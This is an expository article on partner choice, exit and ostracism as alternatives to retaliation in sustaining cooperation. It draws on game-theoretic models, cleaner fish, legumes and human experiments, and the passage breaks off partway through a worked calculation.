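# Partner choice, ostracism and exit as alternatives to retaliation

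## Ways of answering a partner who defects

Partner choice, exit and ostracism are ways of protecting cooperation by controlling who deals with whom. Partner choice means comparing candidates before dealing with one of them, exit means leaving a bad partner, and ostracism means that several members of a group refuse to deal with the same individual. Biologists, economists, anthropologists and game theorists study all three as alternatives to retaliation, in which the injured party stays in the relationship and makes the offender worse off. These alternatives matter most where no court or other authority enforces bargains, because an agent who cooperates with everyone there invites exploitation.

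### The prisoner's dilemma and the two classic ways to retaliate

The usual model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. To cooperate is to pay a cost *c* that gives the partner a larger benefit *b*; to defect is to withhold it. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, use this form of the game, and with the values from their worked examples, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the player who chooses the row gets:

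| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. The same is true for the partner, so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Taking turns at exploiting each other would also be worse than mutual cooperation, since each player would average (3 − 1)/2 = 1 a round.

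An unconditional cooperator who meets a steady defector lands in the top right cell every round, losing 1 while the defector gains 3.

When a pair plays repeatedly, each player can make cooperation depend on what the partner has done, so a defector risks losing the partner's future cooperation. Suppose the pair meets again after each round with continuation probability δ = 0.8. The pair then plays 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average, so the unconditional cooperator can expect to lose a total of 5, while two players who cooperate throughout can expect to gain 10 each.

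The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against a steady defector, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating saves 1 immediately but forgoes 3 in the next round, when the tit-for-tat player defects in return. That round occurs with probability 0.8, so the expected loss is 2.4. In general, a defection leaves the defector worse off when δ*b* exceeds *c*, which here means any δ above one third.

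Grim trigger is harsher. Its user cooperates until the partner first defects, then never cooperates again. One defection still saves the partner 1, but it now loses them 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 8. With payoffs of this form, both threats start to deter defection at the same δ of one third, but above that value the expected loss is much larger under grim trigger.

Grim trigger, the heavier threat, did worse than tit-for-tat in practice. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which entrants submitted rules for the repeated game, and tit-for-tat won both. Axelrod (2000) reports in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that grim trigger came 7th of 14 entries in the first and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it was the lowest of the 39 rules that never defected first. Its user could not announce the threat in advance, so partners who tried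 an occasional defection learned of the penalty only once it was permanent, and then both sides suffered. A single move misread as a defection also triggers this permanent penalty.

### What the standard model leaves out

Retaliation looks like the natural remedy partly because the standard model permits little else. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) specifies that players cannot make enforceable threats or commitments, leave the interaction, or change each other's payoffs. They also have no reliable reputations to go by, because nobody watches anybody else's games. A player can therefore answer a defection only by cooperating or defecting in the next round.

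The assumption that players cannot leave matters most for partner choice. It keeps a pair together until chance separates them. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, accept this for animals with neighbouring territories, which usually cannot choose their neighbours, but they think it is plainly false for many other relationships. Graser and colleagues place human relationships on a spectrum between pairs who can never part and pairs who can part after any round.

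### Five answers to a bad delivery

A baker buys flour every week from the same miller. She pays in advance, which costs her 1 and is worth 3 to the miller, who is short of cash. He cleans and dries the grain carefully, which costs him 1 and is worth 3 to her. One week the flour arrives damp and full of grit. She loses 1 and he gains 3. If the two are free to part and third parties can hear about the flour, she can respond in five ways.

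| Answer | What the baker does | Who pays | What the miller loses | What the baker must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect back | Keeps ordering but stops paying in advance | Both, 2 a week each, if good dealing would otherwise have resumed | 3 for each week without advance payment | What he did last time |
| Pay to punish | Hires a carter to block the mill road for a day | The baker, whatever he does next | A day's trade | That the fault was his, and how to hurt him |
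| Leave | Takes her custom to another miller | The baker, in search and in the risk of a second bad miller | Her custom, until he replaces her | How he treated her |
| Refuse the next deal | Turns him away when he comes back with an offer | The baker, if the offer was a good one | One sale | Who is making the offer |
| Warn others so that all refuse | Tells the other bakers in town | Every baker who gives up a supplier | Every sale in town | His name, and how to reach the others |

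Defecting back saves the baker 1 a week if the miller was going to cheat again anyway. But if he would have reformed, or if the grit was an accident, it leaves each of them earning 0 a week instead of 2. With costly punishment, the baker spends money on top of what she has already lost, and she recovers it only if the miller reforms and she is still his customer. If he reforms, all his other customers also get better flour, without having paid the carter.

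Leaving a partner and refusing one require different knowledge. To leave, the baker needs only her own experience of dealing with the miller. She need not remember him afterwards if the market is large enough that they are unlikely to meet again. To refuse him next spring, she must recognise him, and she may buy from him again if he has changed the name of his business.

A warning multiplies the miller's loss, and the baker loses almost nothing by giving it. Her neighbours bear the loss instead, because they may have to turn down flour that would have been good. They also need some reason to believe her, since a baker with a grudge could tell the same story. Such information can do much to sustain cooperation where people rarely deal with each other twice. Axelrod discusses a model by the sociologists Vincent Buskens and Jeroen Weesie in which each person deciding whether to trust someone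 may pass on what she knows to the next. Cooperation can then benefit even someone who will never meet the same partner again, though how well this works depends heavily on who talks to whom.

### Partner control and partner choice

Biologists divide these answers into partner control and partner choice. Partner control means changing a partner's behaviour through rewards and penalties within the relationship. Partner choice means selecting whom to deal with, either by comparing candidates or by leaving and searching again. For example, a baker uses partner control when she penalises her miller by paying late, and partner choice when she compares three millers before ordering from one.

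Animals that live in groups tend to do most for the companions who do most for them. This pattern could come from rewarding and penalising partners or from choosing between them. Schino and Aureli (2017), in *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, argue that it is the sum of both processes, and that choice is the more important one in primates. An animal that prefers generous companions, and whose companions do the same, will give most where it receives most, even if it never withholds a favour in response to a slight.

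Exit is both a form of partner choice and a penalty for the partner left behind. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that for the deserted partner it can work much as a defection does in the repeated game. When the baker leaves the miller, the size of his penalty depends on his outside option, meaning what he would get if the present relationship ended. If another trusting baker walks in the next morning and pays in advance, he collects 3 again and has lost nothing. Had the first baker been tied to him and stopped paying in advance, he would have been stuck at 0. Noë and Hammerstein noted in 1994 that the freedom to switch lets a victim punish a cheat by replacing him, but also lets a cheat move on before the victim can retaliate. Much of the disagreement between defenders of exit and defenders of retaliation is about which effect is larger.

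The baker's outside option also matters. If she stays and defects back, she gets 0 a week. A new miller who is honest is worth 2 a week for five weeks on average, or 10. With a dishonest one, she loses 1 in the first week, after which she can defect back and lose no more. If searching is free, she should leave as long as more than one in eleven of the millers she might find is honest. The share of honest millers can be lower than that, and then, as Graser and colleagues observe, a player does better to stay in the current match than to waste a round of cooperation on another defector.

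### Who is left in the matching pool

The millers she might find are a biased sample of all millers. In the model of Graser and colleagues, everyone whose partnership has just ended enters a matching pool and is randomly paired with someone else in it. Some are there because their pair broke up at random, which happens to every pair with probability 1 − δ, and others because they left a partner or a partner left them. Good partners who have found each other stay out of the pool.

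Suppose half of a very large population are cooperators who stay with a cooperator and leave a defector after one round, while the other half always defect and never leave. The pool is then also half cooperators and half defectors, so for every new pair of cooperators, two mixed pairs and one pair of defectors form. With δ = 0.8, pairs of the same type last five rounds on average and mixed pairs last only one. At any moment, the population therefore contains five pairs of cooperators and five pairs of defectors for every two mixed pairs. A cooperator has a cooperating partner five times in six, compared with once in six for a defector.

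This is called assortment, which means that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. The usual measure, *r*, is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does, which here is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. The average cooperator now earns 3 × 5/6 − 1 = 1.5 a round, and the average defector earns 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. If nobody could leave and the cooperators always cooperated, *r* would be 0, and cooperators would average 0.5 and defectors 1.5. Cooperators earn more than defectors whenever *rb* is greater than *c*.

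Cooperators have a smaller advantage if the defectors move too. Suppose defectors leave every partner after one round, a tactic called defect-and-run. Cooperators still make up half the population but only about 31 percent of the pool, because only they form lasting pairs. They earn about 1.07 a round, against the defectors' 0.93. Defectors do better when nearly everyone is a cooperator, because the few defectors then find a new cooperator to exploit almost every time and earn close to 3, while the cooperators earn 2.

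### How the field came to partner choice

Models of retaliation reached biologists about ten years before models of partner choice. In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published an article in *Science* that brought the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players cannot change partners, to a wide audience in biology. Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing mechanisms for the evolution of co-operation*, then separated two mechanisms that others had treated as one. Under "partner fidelity" the same individuals meet repeatedly and can penalise each other later, whereas under partner choice they may meet only once, and cooperation depends on one side's ability to select the other. In 1994 and 1995 Noë and Hammerstein published two papers on biological markets, in which organisms compare the offers of several possible partners as traders do. Their 1994 model leaves out cheating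 to isolate the effects of supply and demand. In 2016 Hammerstein and Noë called the earlier repeated-game work "partner control models without outside options" and attributed the long neglect of choice to historical accident. They also complained that few of the animal examples offered for the repeated game had survived scrutiny. Although they favour their own theory, they do not ask biologists to give up partner control, and they describe the theory as an extension of it. More recent models, including Graser and colleagues', let the same player either defect in return or leave, so the two responses can compete within one population.

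## The case for choosing among partners

Suppose three millers sell flour in the baker's town and she can inspect all three before she orders. Each miller has a reason to clean his grain even if she cannot punish him afterwards, because she won't order flour that is worse than his rivals'. Noë and Hammerstein built their theory of biological markets on this kind of competition, and Pat Barclay, Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André have since applied it to human cooperation. They hold that wherever individuals can compare partners, the partners compete to be chosen, and that this competition produces most of the cooperation earlier theorists expected from retaliation.

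### Outbidding and the terms of exchange

Individuals who can choose their partners will prefer the one from whom they expect the largest net gain. They may judge this from past dealings, the current one, or an advertisement such as a flower's petals. Rival candidates then improve their offers by giving more or asking for less in return. Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, calls this outbidding. A cheat is a candidate with a bad offer, so choosers who pursue their own gain select against cheats as a side effect. They don't need to intend to deter anyone, and they use no effort or resources to harm the cheat.

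Tit-for-tat explains why a partner does not defect, but outbidding also affects how much the partner gives. In the prisoner's dilemma every cooperator gives the same amount, whereas a real miller can deliver better or worse flour. If two millers compete for one baker, each has reason to improve his flour until the extra work would leave him no profit. If two bakers depend on one miller, he can sell them poor flour at a high price, up to the point where they would rather close the shop. Noë thinks that biologists can usually predict which way these terms will move when supply or demand changes, but not the exact rate of exchange.

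Monkeys provide some of the simplest examples. Hammerstein and Noë describe an experiment by Cécile Fruteau and colleagues, who gave a low-ranking female vervet monkey the ability to provide food for her group. The others groomed her in return. After the experimenters created a second provider, neither received nearly as much grooming as the first had alone. Female baboons like to handle other females' infants, but they must groom the mother first. They groom for longer when the group has fewer infants. This holds whether the mother ranks above or below them, although rank also affects how long they must groom, because a dominant animal can use force.

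### How choosiness and cooperativeness evolve together

Individuals can compete to be chosen as partners only once natural selection has produced choosers, and choosing takes time and effort. John McNamara, Zoltan Barta, Lutz Fromhage and Alasdair Houston showed in a 2008 model how choosiness could arise in a population that starts out uncooperative. According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, members of a large population play in pairs over many rounds, and each does best in any single round by leaving the hard work to its partner. Each has a fixed cooperativeness, which is the effort it puts into producing benefits for its partner, and a fixed choosiness, which is the lowest cooperativeness it will accept. Neither trait changes in response to a partner, so there is no bargaining or tit-for-tat. After each round, as Yam explains in *Choosiness for Cooperation*, players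 can stay together or "divorce" and take new partners at random, though the search itself lowers their payoff.

Choosiness is worthwhile only if better partners exist and the chooser will live long enough to benefit from one. For example, suppose that an individual who makes an effort of *e* loses *e* each round and gives its partner 3*e*. If everybody makes an effort of 0.5, a new partner gives the same as the old one, and whatever the chooser gives up to search is wasted.

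Now suppose half the population makes an effort of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average is still 0.5, but a lazy partner gives 0.6 a round and a hard-working one gives 2.4. A random replacement gives 1.5 on average, 0.9 more than a lazy partner. If a search reduces the payoff by 3, leaving a lazy partner is worthwhile when at least four rounds remain. More rounds are needed if lazy individuals are over-represented in the matching pool, as they will be once others start leaving them.

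Selection for effort gets stronger as choosiness spreads. A lazy individual saves 0.6 a round compared with a hard-working one. If every partner is choosy, each leaves after one round, and the lazy individual loses 3 finding a replacement every time. If only one partner in ten is choosy, the lazy individual soon settles with an undemanding partner and keeps the saving. As effort rises, individuals can also demand more of a partner and still expect to find one who meets the demand, so effort and choosiness increase together.

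The process continues only while some partners cooperate less than others. If everybody became equally cooperative, choosers would again spend effort on searches that gained them nothing. Selection would then stop favouring choosiness, and less cooperative behaviour could return. In real populations, mutation and chance events during development keep individuals different. McNamara and Leimar (2010), in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, argue that such differences can fundamentally change a game, although theorists often leave them out as noise.

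In the model in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015), cooperation survived even when rejecting a partner greatly reduced an individual's chance of playing at all. When each rejection halved that chance, cooperation was still about 80 percent, and 43 percent of individuals were choosy. When each rejection cut the chance to a tenth, cooperation was still 72 percent. The model assumes that individuals know how their group-mates have behaved, and getting such information is often the hard part of choosing.

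*On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) derives the disadvantage of being choosy from how quickly individuals meet new partners and how quickly relationships end. Someone who can find a partner in a day and keep that partner for a year should be picky, while someone who must search for a month to find a partner who will stay a week should take almost anyone.

A plentiful supply of partners is not always enough. Two chimpanzees who want to hunt together also need something to hunt. Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, simulated 100 individuals who moved freely among patches of food and shared each patch with whoever else was there. An individual who invested *x* in cooperation, among companions who invested *y* on average, received

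F(*n*) × (5*x* + 5*y* − *x*²/2),

where F(*n*) is highest when the number of individuals on the patch, *n*, is ideal. The best investment for a selfish individual is 5, and the best for the group is 10. The simulated individuals could not adjust their investment to what their companions invested, which ruled out retaliation.

When the ideal group was a pair, investment evolved above the selfish level only if there were at least 50 patches, one for each pair. With fewer patches, every site was crowded and nobody gained by attracting another companion. When the ideal group was three or more, extra cooperation did not evolve under the same penalty for groups of the wrong size. Ecoffet and colleagues offer this as a reason why nobody has documented partner choice in the collective hunts of chimpanzees or pack-hunting carnivores. It also narrows the claim for partner choice considerably, since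 a chooser needs several opportunities to compare as well as several acquaintances.

### Competing to be the most generous

If people choose the most generous candidate as a partner, candidates have to be more generous than their rivals. The biologist Gilbert Roberts named this competitive altruism in 1998. The generous act requires a sacrifice now but brings access to better partners later. Choosers can reward it with little sacrifice of their own. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) points out that they need not make up the helper's loss, because a place in a mutually beneficial relationship may be reward enough. Costly punishment, by contrast, always requires a sacrifice from the punisher.

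Barclay and Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, looked for this competition in the laboratory. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (2024) outlines the design. Two adults each donated from 0 to 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the donations. A third person then played with one of them. In some sessions chance decided which one, and in others the third person chose. People gave more when the third person could choose than when that person only saw the donations.

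A later experiment, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022), did not find this increase, perhaps because the reward for being chosen was less certain. Barclay and Willer's participants received fresh money to play with if the third person picked them. In the later experiment, the person picked depended on the chooser to send money, and the chooser could send none, so participants had less reason to compete.

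Competition of this kind can also go too far. Barclay (2013), in *Strategies for cooperation in biological markets, especially for humans*, points out that people judge a person's generosity relative to that of rivals. This can lead people to help when nobody needs it, and to attack or suppress others' helpfulness.

Geoffroy, Baumard and André (2019), in *Why cooperation is not running away*, ask how much partners should end up giving. Suppose that an effort of *e* gives the partner 3*e* but takes *e*² from the giver, so each further bit of effort takes more than the last. Two partners who both make effort *e* gain 3*e* − *e*² each. They do best at *e* = 1.5, where each gains 2.25. But if changing partners is free, individuals can hold out for somebody who gives a little more, and anyone who gives a little less than the rest ends up alone. Effort therefore keeps rising past 1.5. At *e* =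 3, each partner receives 9 and loses 9, so both would be as well off if they had never cooperated. In their model, free switching leads to this outcome when each individual's choosiness is fixed.

The outcome changes if individuals can match their demands to their own effort. Somebody who gives 1.5 looks for a partner who also gives 1.5 and refuses those who give less. An individual who raises its effort to 3 can get a partner who gives 3, but the pair has nothing left to share. Individuals therefore compete to form the most profitable partnership, and as the cost of changing partners approaches zero, effort evolves towards the level that is best for both partners. Geoffroy and colleagues suggest that this is why people often seem to take efficiency into account when they cooperate. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, places more emphasis on the competition itself and argues that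 mutual benefit only partly explains morality, since people also invest strategically in looking like desirable partners.

Individuals who can choose among partners have less reason to help them when nobody is looking. In the model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025), an individual who can easily replace a partner has little stake in that partner's survival. Partner choice usually increases observed help but reduces unobserved help. A partner who falls ill is especially at risk of being deserted when help matters most.

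### Cleaner fish and their clients

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, known as its clients. It prefers to eat their protective mucus, so it is always tempted to cheat. A cleaner keeps to a "station" of a few cubic metres and may deal with more than 2,000 visits a day. Its clients include both species that range over several stations, and so can switch to another cleaner, and species that live within reach of only one. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *The Ubiquitous Influence of Partner Choice*, call these choosy and resident clients.

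Cleaners serve choosy clients first. On a reef in Egypt, when a choosy client and a resident client invited a cleaner at the same time, the cleaner went to the choosy one in 65 of 66 cases. Cleaners left a resident to serve a choosy client 51 times, and did the reverse once. Larger fish carry more parasites, but size does not explain the preference, because the choosy client was the smaller of the two in 33 of these cases.

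Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter offered captive cleaner fish two plates with equal amounts of mashed shrimp, so the food did not differ in quality. If the cleaner began with the "resident" plate, they took the "choosy" plate away. The resident plate either stayed in the tank or came back after a moment, as a resident client would. After 10 to 15 trials, the typical cleaner went to the choosy plate first about 80 percent of the time.

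Choosy clients do switch cleaners after being treated badly. After a cleaner had bitten them, long-nosed parrotfish went to a different station for their next cleaning about 90 percent of the time. After a visit without conflict, they returned to the same station 65 percent of the time. Clients also learn by watching how cleaners treat other clients. Those that had probably watched a peaceful visit almost always invited the cleaner to inspect them, while those that had watched a conflict typically did so only 15 percent of the time.

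Fish that visit in large schools seem to lose this protection. A client jolts when a cleaner bites it, so researchers count jolts to measure cheating. Fish of two species jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds when they visited in schools, but only about 5 times when they visited alone. Cleaners may bite schooling fish more often because a fish that will not leave its school cannot leave the cleaner either.

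*Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2008) presents a model that connects these findings to supply and demand. In the model, the cleaner decides how much to bite and the client decides when to leave. The client's benefit from losing parasites grows more and more slowly as the visit goes on, while the damage from biting grows steadily. The client therefore leaves when another moment with this cleaner would bring less than its average gain from searching and being cleaned elsewhere, and it reaches that point sooner if the cleaner bites more.

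The longer a cleaner must wait for its next client, the more it loses when a client leaves early. When clients are plentiful, the wait is short and the cleaner bites a lot. As clients become scarcer it bites less, and if they are scarce enough and the temptation is modest, it does best never to bite.

Field evidence for that last step is weaker. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe a model with more detail about how cleaners forage, in which greater demand for cleaning can make the service worse or better. A field experiment also failed to confirm the simple market prediction that service gets worse as demand grows.

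### Predators get the best service

If partner choice were the main thing preventing cheating, cleaners should bite choosy clients less than residents. Bshary and Noë tested this prediction, and it largely failed. Choosy clients that did not prey on fish jolted less on average than resident ones, but the difference was not significant among species of similar size. Predators were the clients that cleaners hardly ever bit. About 15 percent of client species hunt fish the size of a cleaner, and their typical jolt rate was zero, whether or not they could go elsewhere.

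Resident clients that cannot eat the cleaner instead chase it after more than 60 percent of bites. The chase nearly always ends the visit, so the client loses some cleaning. But chasing works, since the typical jolt rate on the client's next visit was zero, compared with the usual 5 or so per 100 seconds. Bshary and Noë conclude that the ability to retaliate seems to be the most effective protection against biting, and that chasing by residents works about as well as switching by choosy clients.

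This is a serious objection to the stronger claims for partner choice, especially because Noë helped found market theory. The market explains which clients have to wait much better than it explains which ones get bitten. But the comparison does not show that retaliation is better in general, because a predator can kill the cleaner with one bite, and few cooperating partners can make a threat like that. Among the other clients, switching and chasing worked about equally well, but chasers have to spend effort on punishing the cleaner, while switchers only have to swim to the next station. The comparison was also between different species, which may differ in more than their diet and range.

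Another experiment suggests that choosy clients do not need to show in advance that they will punish a bite, since they can leave after one. Bshary moved cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast, to places where the local clients did not know them. Resident clients fled from the newcomers in 16 percent of encounters and chased them without provocation in 26 percent. The newcomers did not bite and spent much of their time stroking the residents with their fins, which brings a cleaner no food. Choosy clients dealt with the same cleaners normally from the start.

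### Plants that stop feeding unproductive bacteria

Soya beans and other legumes have bacteria called rhizobia in small nodules on their roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen from the air, turning it into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with sugars and oxygen. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so a strain that took the sugars but fixed no nitrogen would seem to have an advantage. But because one plant has many nodules, it can in effect compare how much nitrogen each one supplies.

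In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues made normally cooperative bacteria act as cheats by replacing the air around soya bean nodules with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria almost no nitrogen to fix. These bacteria reproduced about half as much as those that could fix nitrogen normally. The plant appeared to reduce their oxygen supply, a response that requires neither memory nor a nervous system.

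Hammerstein and Noë treat legumes' sanctions against root bacteria as a special form of partner choice, in which a large organism eliminates its unproductive partners. The sanctions fit partner control at least as well, since the bacteria remain in the root and the plant makes them worse off. Legumes are therefore good evidence that selective investment can protect cooperation, but not that partner choice can do so without a penalty.

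The probable origin of such sanctions gives the market view stronger support. Yucca plants abort flowers in which a pollinating moth has laid too many eggs. The first plants to do this could not have gained from its effect on moth evolution, because that effect would take many generations. Hammerstein and Noë think it more likely that yuccas already had a way to stop wasting resources on damaged flowers. On this account, being selective benefited the plants long before it deterred any moths.

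### People who can change their links

Human experiments can vary the freedom to choose partners while keeping everything else the same. For *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* (2011), David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis recruited 785 people online and put them in networks of about 20. In each round a player either cooperated, paying 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or defected, paying nothing. Players had to treat all their neighbours the same way, so anyone who retaliated by defecting also hurt the neighbours who had cooperated.

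Cooperation declined in networks where the links stayed fixed and in those where the experimenters reshuffled them every round. It also declined when players could revise their links slowly, with 10 percent of pairs coming up for revision each round, but it stayed high when the share was 30 percent. Before revising a link, players learned what the other person had done in the previous round, and they tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

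For *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (2012), Jing Wang, Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts ran a similar experiment with groups of 24, varying how often players could propose new links and delete old ones. Even slow revision raised cooperation a good deal, and faster revision added progressively less. The two experiments therefore gave different results on how often players must be able to revise their links for cooperation to rise, but in both, people cooperated more when they could revise them often.

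Wang and colleagues also found that, under ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperators came to be mostly linked to one another, chiefly because they avoided forming links with defectors. They seldom cut existing links, which reduced cooperation. When the experimenters changed the payoffs so that cooperators did cut links with defectors, cooperation rose higher and lasted longer. Refusing a new partner and leaving an old one are thus separate habits. In both experiments, players knew something about potential partners before choosing, which people meeting strangers may not.

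### Hunter-gatherers who avoid cheats

In laboratory games, people will often pay to punish someone who has cheated, even when they cannot gain by it. Some theorists concluded that such altruistic punishment had shaped human evolution by helping groups of punishers outcompete other groups. Baumard (2010), in *Has punishment played a role in the evolution of cooperation?*, reads the anthropological literature as showing that hunter-gatherers rarely punish cheats, and instead avoid dealing with them and switch to other partners. Baumard concludes that cooperation evolved because individuals competed to be chosen by cooperative partners, and that nobody needed to sacrifice anything to discipline cheats.

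Baumard argues that punishment in large societies is not altruistic, because institutions reward the people who carry it out. Self-interest can also explain much of the punishment in laboratory games. A player who punishes a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that exploitation will have consequences in later rounds. Baumard accepts that this could have benefited the punisher in ancestral societies, where the same people often met again. This concession applies to retaliation between regular partners and does not weaken the argument against punishment by people who gain nothing from it.

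Punishment can also provoke revenge, which is much less likely with avoidance. Baumard notes that Inuit communities sometimes had a condemned man's close kinsmen execute him, to guard against a blood feud.

The rarity of punishment in the record is hard to interpret. A threat that works seldom has to be carried out, so an ethnographer who lived with a well-behaved band might see no punishment. Field notes may also understate avoidance, because a beating is easier to notice than an invitation that never comes. However, *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* (Smith, 2019), a dissertation on living foragers in Tanzania, presents its findings as evidence against partner choice models.

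### Does choice replace partner control?

Being avoided is itself a penalty, because a forager whom nobody will hunt with may go hungry even if the others did not intend a punishment. For this reason, Hammerstein and Noë call market theory an extension of partner control. Noë was less conciliatory in 2016, when he compared partner control to a deflating hot-air balloon.

The conciliatory version of the case fits the evidence better. When a parrotfish leaves after a cleaner fish bites it, the cleaner has a reason to behave only because it loses a meal. But choosing among several candidates also gives each of them a reason to offer more than the others, whereas retaliation only gives a partner a reason to stop cheating. The chooser also benefits directly from taking the better offer, even if the rejected candidate never improves.

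Both advantages shrink as searching becomes harder. Noë observes that when searching is too hard for either side to look for anyone else, and cooperation could still benefit both, the two have to deal with each other and partner control takes over. But very easy switching favours defect-and-run. Leimar and McNamara note two remedies that modellers have found: partners can get better at detecting cheats, or switching can become harder.

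## The case for leaving when strangers are unknown

Some theorists hold that cooperation can survive among anonymous strangers as long as people keep the partners who treat them well and leave those who don't. For example, a baker new to a large city cannot choose among millers by their records, because nobody she knows has dealt with any of them. She can only order from one, see what arrives, and then stay with that miller or leave.

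### A rule that needs almost no memory

Out-for-tat, a rule Nahoko Hayashi named in 1993, is to cooperate with every new partner, stay while the partner cooperates, and leave after the first defection. A player who follows it never defects, unlike a tit-for-tat player, and doesn't need to remember the partners she has left.

Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, ran a contest among strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose players could leave after each game. To represent a large, anonymous market society, Schuessler left out memory, reputations and any way to identify or trace defectors. Most theorists thought that cooperation needed at least some of these, but self-interested cooperation could still emerge without them.

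Others reached similar results. Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton argued in 1992 that it can be rational to deal honestly with everybody and to answer a cheat by leaving, without cheating back. In 2004 Athena Aktipis simulated agents that moved around and played with whoever they met. Her "walk away" rule, which is out-for-tat for agents that can move, competed successfully with rules that retaliate and need more memory. Luis Izquierdo, Segismundo Izquierdo and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied the same mechanism in 2010 under the name conditional dissociation. In a 2014 model they removed the other factors that might have supported cooperation, and the ability to leave was still enough to sustain a significant amount of it, provided individuals lived long enough.

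When partners can leave, pairs of cooperators last, while defectors keep returning to the matching pool. This assortment protects cooperators even if nobody can recognise a defector in advance.

### Defect-and-run

The obvious objection is that a defector can leave too. Suppose that residents all cooperate from the first round, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 as before. They each earn *b* − *c* = 2 a round. A runner, who defects on each partner and leaves at once, earns *b* = 3 a round. Neither a higher continuation probability δ nor the threat of a partner leaving deters the runner, because he never stays for a second round.

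Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, turned this into a general result. If players can leave and learn nothing about a new partner's past, there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in the first round of every partnership. (In an equilibrium, nobody could earn more by switching to another rule.) In such a population, a player who defects and leaves after every round always gets the highest payoff in the game, while no existing member can average more than the payoff of mutual cooperation. Populations of tit-for-tat or grim trigger players therefore can't be equilibria, since both rules begin by cooperating.

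The biologists Lee Alan Dugatkin and David Sloan Wilson had already described the problem in 1991. Their Rover strategy exploits the cooperators in one patch of habitat and moves to another before they can retaliate. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar showed in 1993 that such mobility can seriously restrict the evolution of cooperation. The size of the effect depends on how long free-riders must search for their next victim.

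Time spent searching for a new partner can make running less profitable than staying. Suppose that the search takes one round, in which the searcher earns nothing. With δ = 0.8, a resident cooperates for five rounds on average and then searches for one, so she earns 10 in six rounds, or 1.67 a round. The runner searches after every deal and earns 3 in two rounds, or 1.5 a round. With these numbers, running is no longer the better strategy once the search takes more than about 0.7 rounds. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz had made a similar argument about the labour market in 1984, when they proposed that unemployment disciplines workers because a worker who loses a job for shirking can't immediately find another.

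If a new partner is always available, runners can enter the population but can't take it over. The table shows what happens in a population of out-for-tat players and runners when δ = 0.8 and searching is free.

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators in the matching pool | A cooperator earns | A runner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 31% | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
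| 90% | 70% | 1.77 | 2.11 |
| 99% | 95% | 1.97 | 2.86 |

As runners multiply, they meet fewer victims, and once they make up 25 percent of the population they earn no more than cooperators. When cooperators make up between 25 and 75 percent of the population, they earn more than runners, so a population that starts in this range moves towards 75 percent cooperators and stays there.

This partly reconciles the objection with Schuessler's result. In *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, EdK-Group ran simulations where players could exploit a partner, leave, and find another who knew nothing about them. This setting was highly unfavourable to uncooperative players, although EdK-Group had expected hit-and-run exploitation to thrive. The result held with a wider set of strategies, including some that stayed with defectors and tried to reform them.

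Out-for-tat has a more serious problem when cooperators are rare. If they make up less than a quarter of the population, they lose so much to runners that they die out. The rule can therefore protect existing cooperation, but a few users can't get cooperation started.

### Making a new start expensive

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara deter players who defect and then leave by making the beginning of every relationship unrewarding. Their players defect for a fixed number of rounds with each new partner, then cooperate, and they leave if the partner ever departs from this pattern. The researchers call the opening rounds the trust-building phase. Although both sides defect during this phase, Graser and colleagues explain that the trust comes from staying. Somebody who stays after an unrewarding round gives up the chance to go elsewhere because she expects cooperation later.

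For the baker and a new miller, one opening round might be a week when she pays nothing in advance and he takes no special care with the grain. They start cooperating in the second week. Neither gains by cooperating sooner. If she pays in advance in the first week, she loses 1, and under Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's version of the rule the miller also leaves, because that week did not end in mutual defection.

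Take δ = 0.8 again. In any round, 80 percent of pairs have survived from the round before and cooperate, and the other 20 percent are new and defect. Residents therefore average

δ(*b* − *c*) = 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

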